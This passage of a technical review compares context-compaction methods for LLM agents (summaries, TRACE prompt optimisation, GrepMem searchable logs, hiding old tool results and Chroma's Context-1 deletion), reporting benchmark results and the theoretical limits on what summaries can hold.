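This near-tie is specific to the setting, because AppWorld agents can fetch lost data again from the applications. Min and colleagues expect summaries to do better on tasks that depend on accumulated knowledge, as summaries did in the SumOne search tests. Even within AppWorld, the near-tie at 4,000 tokens did not hold on the test tasks. MiniMax-M3 succeeded more often with summaries (71.4% of runs, against 63.7% with recent history), while Kimi K2.7 Code succeeded more often with recent history (58.3%, against 46.1% with summaries).

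To find out why summaries sometimes did no better, the researchers looked at the last decision of each run, where the agent had declared the task complete. They gave the model three versions of the history at that point and sampled ten next actions for each. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the results were:

| History available | Ended the task | Ended it in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
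| Recent turns only | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

When given a summary, the agent often kept working on a task it had already finished. The original run had ended with the same summary in context, so the choice of decision points should, if anything, favour summaries. The agent stopped more often when given recent turns, but this does not necessarily show better judgement. An agent that has forgotten most of the task may stop too readily, and the test has no unfinished tasks that would reveal this.

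A second test measured how much the newest turns influenced the agent's next action. Min and colleagues compared the agent's mix of choices with the mix it would have produced given the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the newest turns stayed in their original form, 0.233 when the compactor summarised them, and 0.289 when the harness left them out. By this measure, summarising the turns removed about 60% of their influence.

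When the agents continued from 590 compaction points, their first actions after compaction caused about 11 more errors per 100 than when the newest turns were left intact. The agents also repeated more of their earlier calls over the next few actions.

### Optimising the compaction prompt

Min and colleagues' remedy, TRACE, rewrites the compaction prompt and leaves the models unchanged. At each of 12 compaction points, the compactor writes three summaries. The agent continues from each one for a few actions, and a program counts how many more errors and repeated calls it makes than it did before compaction. Another model receives the best and worst summaries from each point, but not the agent's subsequent actions, and proposes five new prompts. The researchers test these on a separate set of tasks and keep the prompt with which the agent solves the most tasks twice in a row.

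On the test tasks, MiniMax-M3's success rate with summaries rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, still below its 85.7% with the full history. When Kimi K2.7 Code used the prompt developed with MiniMax-M3, its success rate with summaries rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with the full history.

That last result suggests that TRACE does more than preserve history. The winning prompt contains facts about AppWorld, such as how to look up the user's relatives and which call ends a task. The compactor can put these facts into every summary, which could spare the agent from searching its earlier turns for them. A search agent would need a different prompt, so these gains are weak evidence of how much TRACE would help one.

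### Why mostly accurate text can mislead

A few wrong entries can cause trouble because agents act on individual entries. The AppWorld summaries each contained about ten decisions and open tasks, and 8% of those in the labelled sample were wrong. At that rate, a typical summary would contain nearly one entry that leads to a failed check if the agent follows it. The real rate is probably lower because half the sample came from failed runs.

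Nothing in the text distinguishes that entry from the others. "Send the movie list" reads the same whether the user said it or the compactor inferred it, and the agent no longer has the tool results to check it against. In the original history, the agent could see which statements came from a tool, which were its own earlier guesses, and the order of events, including a final call that had just succeeded. A summary may list that call among several completed steps, followed by next steps that give the agent a reason to continue.

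Labelling the whole summary as background may not help much. The agent system Hermes adds a notice to each summary telling the agent to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". In Min and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 65.2% of runs with Hermes's prompt and notice, and in 71.4% with OpenClaw's prompt, which has no notice. The two prompts also use different headings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the notice's effect, but the notice did not solve the problem.

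### Applying the remedies to search

Source-judged compaction would probably not have prevented the clearest error in CompAct-Bench. A compactor wrongly listed Emmanuel College as the answer to the question about the school with a Latin name, but the college's name and founding date came from a real search result, so the entry had a source. Pruning might have removed the false clue about a gold-rush town, but the agent had searched for that phrase, so pages containing it could have made the clue look well supported.

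Pruning could also harm search. An entry such as "We ruled out this college because it combined three schools" records a decision, and the tool results may contain only the facts behind it. If the judge deletes the entry, the agent may investigate the same college again. Pruning kept 84% to 93% of decisions in AppWorld and OfficeBench, but nobody has measured what happens to rejected candidates in a long web search.

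TRACE would need a different signal for search agents. In AppWorld, an agent that loses its place often makes a call that fails or repeats an earlier one. A search agent pursuing the wrong candidate can write new, valid queries for dozens of turns, and TRACE's program would count no errors.

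## How much a short summary can hold, and keeping the full record searchable

A better compaction prompt can improve a summary, but it can't make a short text hold everything in a long one. Suppose one agent finds that a company had 412 employees, another finds 421, and the compactor writes "about 400 employees" for both. Both agents then read the same words, so neither can give the exact figure, however capable its model is. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to show that a compactor can't guarantee a summary will keep what later steps need unless it knows what those steps will be.

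### Room for 20 values out of 100

Suppose an agent has collected 100 unrelated ten-digit account numbers, but its summary has room for only 20. If a user later asks for one of the 100 at random, the agent can answer 20% of the time. Guessing barely improves this, since a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. But if the compactor had been given a list of the numbers the user would ask for, and the list had no more than 20, it could have kept those and the agent could answer every question.

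*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states the general rule as an inequality:

*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*).

*X* is the history, *Z* is the summary and *A* is the answer to a later question. *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so the summary can't reveal more about the answer than the history does. This limit applies when the summary depends only on the history. A compactor that adds facts from its training can exceed it, and so can a search agent that goes back to the web, though that takes more turns.

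### Two games

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats compaction as a game in which the compactor has limited space and must finish before it sees the question. In the Context Selection Game, the compactor can only choose which items in the history to keep, as when a harness deletes old messages. In the Context Generation Game, it can write anything that fits, as when a model writes a summary.

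The main result links the generation game to an older problem in computer science. One person holds the history, another holds the question, and the first may send the second a single message. The shortest message that allows a reliable answer is exactly as long as the shortest adequate summary. The proof is simple, because writing a summary and sending a message are the same task. Known results about these messages therefore also apply to summaries.

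For example, a user might ask whether any of a project's software packages appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. If the answer has to be right for every possible list, a summary of the project's packages needs about as much space as the full inventory. A search agent faces a similar question when it checks whether it has already ruled out any of a new set of candidates.

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that a compactor that can write freely can need less space than one that can only select items to keep. Suppose a history can contain any of 1,024 possible items, and naming one takes ten bits. To record which items are present, the compactor that writes freely needs 1,024 bits, one yes or no for each possible item. The one that selects needs up to 10,240 bits, because all 1,024 items may be present.

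These results concern only how much information a summary of a given length can hold. No model can write a summary that the theory rules out, but a language model may still be unable to write or read one that the theory allows.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested this with 15,000 web addresses. They put the list in Claude Opus 4.8's context and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize it, with instructions that the summary would be used only to decide whether a given address had been on the list. In each of three runs, they then asked the model about 200 addresses, half of them from the list. Using the summary, the model was wrong about 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of them, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it was wrong about only 2%.

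The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, or less than one bit per address. In that space, a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for recording which items belong to a set, would get about a third of the questions wrong, and even the best possible method would get about a quarter wrong. The model used this limited space poorly, filling it with descriptions of the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sports sites, to guess from later. The published prompt sets no maximum length, so a longer summary could perhaps have kept more. A program that stored the list outside the model would have avoided the problem.

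### Recall at different lengths

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) measured how many facts remain as summaries get shorter. They invented facts about drug compounds, each with a number such as a binding strength of 47.3 nanomolar, so that no model could know them from training. Each model summarised a set of facts and then had to give exact numbers from its summary.

| Length of summary relative to original | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
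|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Opus did at least as well as the example of the account numbers suggests. It could beat that proportion because the facts share most of their wording, so a terse list saves a lot of space. The other models did much worse than the limit requires. A summary half as long as the original could copy half the facts, yet GPT-5.4 got none right. It may have described the data in general terms or written far less than requested. The compactors in CompAct-Bench also rarely hit a requested length. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only 20 questions per test, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

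The paper's most prominent figure is harder to believe. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.5 reduced 2,000 facts to about 3,000 characters and answered 40% of 20 questions, although the same model scored zero with summaries that were proportionally several times longer. If 40% of the facts had survived, the summary would have held 800 of them in fewer than four characters each, barely enough for the numbers without the compound names. On the other 60% of questions, the model replied that it no longer had the information and never gave a wrong number.

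Recall also depends on how many separate details the history contains. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project rules, such as a retry limit of seven, through a conversation of 23,000 characters. A summary one-ninth as long kept 91% of the rules, while only 0% to 15% of the drug facts survived at about the same ratio. The summary had about 2,600 characters, which is ample room for 20 short rules. The share of rules kept fell to 62% after a second compaction and 46% after a third, with more work between compactions. Search histories probably fall between these cases, because most of the text on a web page is irrelevant to the question. At a tenth of the original length, CompAct-Bench's summaries kept about 69% of what the agent needed.

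Nobody seems to have measured which details disappear first. Zahn and Chana name exact numbers, exceptions to general rules and fine distinctions, but they did not test this. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* adds negations, units, dates and rejected options. All of these are plausible, since each takes only a word or two and the sentence still reads well without it. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), the instruction "use type hints everywhere" became a preference for "a consistent code style with type hints", losing the word "everywhere", which had made the instruction strict.

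### GrepMem: a summary and a searchable log

Many agents store their full history on disk but never return to it, partly because summarising it afresh for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. GrepMem, a system that Yang, Shi and Zhao describe in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), lets the agent look things up in the stored history without re-reading it. The name comes from grep, a standard command that finds lines of text matching a pattern. It works like this:

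1. The harness opens a plain-text log and copies every message, tool call and tool result into it.
2. The agent works as usual until its context nears the limit, which was 28,672 tokens out of a window of 32,768 in the tests.
3. The agent's own model writes a summary. The prompt asks for findings with their sources, candidate answers and how well each is verified, failed queries and next steps.
4. The harness adds the summary to the log, clears the context, and restarts the agent from its instructions, the question and the summary.
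5. The harness now also offers a tool that searches the log.
6. The cycle continues until the agent answers or runs out of turns. If it runs out, it has to answer without tools.

Without the log and its search tool, this design is the same as SUPO, which trains a model to search and summarise together. The log gets around the limit on summaries because the agent can read more than the summary. In the example of the company with 412 or 421 employees, the two agents would have identical summaries, but searching their logs for "employees" would return different lines.

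The agent can search for a plain word or a pattern, such as `born in 19\d\d`, which matches "born in" followed by any year from 1900 to 1999. By default, the tool returns ten matching lines at a time, oldest first, each with its neighbouring lines and the turn it came from. It can also count the matches without showing them.

### What the log adds

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with each of several context-management methods and compared the results on five tasks. MemGPT, in the table below, combines summaries with a notepad and a simpler search of past messages.

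| Task | Questions known at the start | Summaries only | Old results hidden | MemGPT | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three research questions per session | yes | 38.1% | 34.8% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| Questions about another agent's run, stored in a file | yes | 45.5% | 44.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Questions about another agent's run, read in pieces | no | 45.2% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Exact values from a stream of records | no | 13.9% | 20.7% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
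| Finding and counting entries in a stream of service logs | no | 6.6% | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |

The biggest gaps are on the two streams, where GrepMem scored 95% to 97% and the methods without a searchable record scored at most 21%. MemGPT did slightly better than GrepMem on exact values, so having a searchable record matters more than GrepMem's particular way of searching it. GrepMem had an advantage on the service logs because its tool counts single lines, while MemGPT's counts whole messages. Training on some similar tasks explains little of GrepMem's lead over summaries, because it scored 93.9% and 75.0% on the two streams before any training.

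The research sessions are closest to ordinary search. The researchers grouped 828 BrowseComp-Plus questions in threes and gave the agent all three at the start, with 60 turns to answer them. GrepMem beat summaries alone by 8.8 points. Sessions with these two methods averaged 25 to 27 compactions, so while the agent worked on other questions, an earlier finding had to stay in the summary through many rewrites, or the agent had to retrieve it from the log.

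But much of that lead comes from a drop in the score for summaries alone. On these sessions, training raised GrepMem's score from 40.9% to 46.9% and lowered the score for summaries alone from 45.2% to 38.1%. The trained GrepMem agent therefore scored only 1.7 points higher than the untrained agent with summaries, which could be chance. Summaries alone also scored 42.9% at the checkpoint before the reported one, so the 8.8-point lead depends partly on when training stopped. The GrepMem agent also had up to ten extra replies to search its log, which didn't count as turns.

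### Why late questions make the gap so large

When the agent knows the question, its compactor can keep the few relevant facts and drop the rest. In the two streams, the agent read between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records before it saw any of the 24 questions, and any record might matter. The model could write at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so a summary could hold at most about 12% of the shortest stream word for word and 0.4% of the longest. With summaries alone, accuracy fell towards zero on some of the longer streams, while GrepMem's accuracy stayed high.

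Asking questions after the run isn't enough by itself to produce such a gap. When the agent read another agent's run in pieces and got the questions afterwards, all four methods in the table scored within 1.2 points of one another. Many of those questions were about why something happened or how a situation changed, and a good summary keeps that kind of information. Even on runs longer than the context window, GrepMem scored 2.3 points higher than summaries alone, which was not a statistically significant difference. A searchable log helps most when the agent needs an exact detail that it had no reason to keep.

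Someone who asks a search agent a single question usually states it before the search begins, so the three-question sessions are a better guide to that use than the 95% to 97% scores. Late questions still arise in ordinary search when a user follows up on a finished report or a new clue makes an old page relevant. In CompAct-Bench's yacht question, searching the log for "yacht" could have recovered the name that most summaries left out, but the agent would still have had to pick it out from the spam.

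### What searching the log costs

| Task | Tokens, summaries only | Tokens, GrepMem | Model calls, summaries only | Model calls, GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three research questions | 1.15 million | 1.22 million | 84 | 88 |
| Agent's run, in a file | 590,000 | 560,000 | 41 | 38 |
| Agent's run, in pieces | 377,000 | 869,000 | 24 | 56 |
| Streams of records and logs | 2.11 million | 2.51 million | 114 | 154 |

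The agent used few extra tokens on the research sessions, and the gain on the streams justified the extra tokens there. On the runs read in pieces, it searched its log about 19 times per run and used 2.3 times as many tokens, for a gain of 0.9 points. It apparently failed to detect that the summary already held what it needed. MemGPT used far more tokens on the streams, at 8.6 million.

The agent also has to guess words that occur in the log. If a page mentions the "Tbilisi State Conservatory", a search for "music school" won't find it. The tool's instructions recommend searching for names, numbers and dates that the agent has already seen, but after compaction the agent may see those only in the summary. The summary therefore has to include enough detail for the agent to know what to search for. The log also keeps any private information that passes through the agent, so an operator has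 to protect the log.

Other systems reduce the guesswork. *CTXAgent* (2026) leaves an index of archived tool results in the context, so the agent can recall a result by its identifier. In *ACM* (2026), a search agent can pick an earlier summary that looks relevant and retrieve details from the messages behind it. KVMEM stores the model's internal representation of the old text and brings back the parts that the model's attention signals mark as relevant, so the agent needs no search words. On long programming tasks, Chai and colleagues report a success rate of 48.4% with KVMEM, compared with 43.8% for compaction alone. KVMEM requires control over how the model runs, which an operator who rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

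### Hiding old tool results

A harness can also shorten the history without rewriting it. Lindenbauer and colleagues replaced tool results more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and kept all of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This saves a lot in software repair, where tool results make up about 84% of the text in an average turn. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of repairs completed and the cost per repair were:

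| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

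Hiding results worked about as well as summarising and usually cost slightly less. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the cost per repair. Most differences in success rates were within the margin of error, but Gemini with reasoning did clearly worse with either method than with its full history.

Hiding old results only slows the growth of the history, because the agent's reasoning still accumulates. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore also tried hiding old results first and summarising only after many more turns. On 50 repairs, this cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone. The number of turns to keep needs tuning for each harness. In a second harness, which retained failed attempts that the first one removed, keeping ten turns made results drastically worse, so the researchers had to raise the number.

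Hiding old results also helps in search, even though the agent may have to find a page again. *GLM-5* reports that hiding all but the latest five rounds of results raised the model's search score from 55.3% to 62.0%. Xia and colleagues kept the latest three turns in full and compared this with summaries on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and xBench-DeepSearch. The average scores were:

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
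|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summaries | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Old results hidden | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Both | 62.9% | 60.2% |

Again, hiding old results worked about as well as summarising. These are large models with context windows of about 200,000 tokens or more. The small model in the GrepMem study had a window of 32,768 tokens. Before training, it scored 18.6% on the three-question sessions when the harness hid old results, compared with 45.2% with summaries. One likely reason is that the model's reasoning alone can take up too much of such a small window. The harness then had to delete old reasoning too, including the agent's notes on what it had found.

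### Letting the agent discard documents

A passage's age is only a rough guide to whether an agent still needs it. Chroma (2026), a search software company, trained a model to choose which passages to delete. The model, Context-1, is a version of gpt-oss-20b that finds documents for a larger model, which then writes the answer. After every turn, the harness shows how much of the token budget the agent has used. Past a certain point, the harness rejects every tool call except deletion, so the agent has to delete passages or finish.

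Like hiding, deletion is a form of selection. The remaining text keeps its original wording, but the deleted text is gone. In Chroma's tests, 94.1% of Context-1's deletions were correct, up from 82.4% for the original model. During training, Chroma rewarded the model for relevant documents it had seen, even if it later deleted them. Without this reward, the model tended to run one or two broad searches and stop.

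Context-1 returned a document containing the answer on 79.8% of tasks, compared with 54.1% for the original model. Chroma trained searching and deleting together, so this gain doesn't show how much the deleting helped. A comparison with larger models suggests that it is mainly a way of coping with a small budget. Chroma ran three of them with a budget of 24,000 tokens and the deletion tool, and again with 200,000 tokens and no deletion. The table shows how often they found a document with the answer:

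| Model | Company filings, 24,000 tokens | Company filings, 200,000 tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 24,000 tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% | 87% | 92% |

The models mostly did better with more room and no deletion. Chroma attributes this to models tending to finish early when they are repeatedly offered the choice of deleting or finishing. The models with more room did make more tool calls, which is consistent with that explanation. But the test raised the budget and removed the deletion tool at the same time, so it can't show whether deletion would help or hurt a model with plenty of room.

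The harness also keeps a list of every passage the agent has seen and leaves those passages out of later searches. This solves the problem that made the summaries of web addresses fail, because a program can easily store an exact list. But it also makes a wrong deletion hard to undo, because the search tool won't return the passage again. The agent would have to remember the document's identifier and open the document directly, or find the passage with the separate pattern-search tool.
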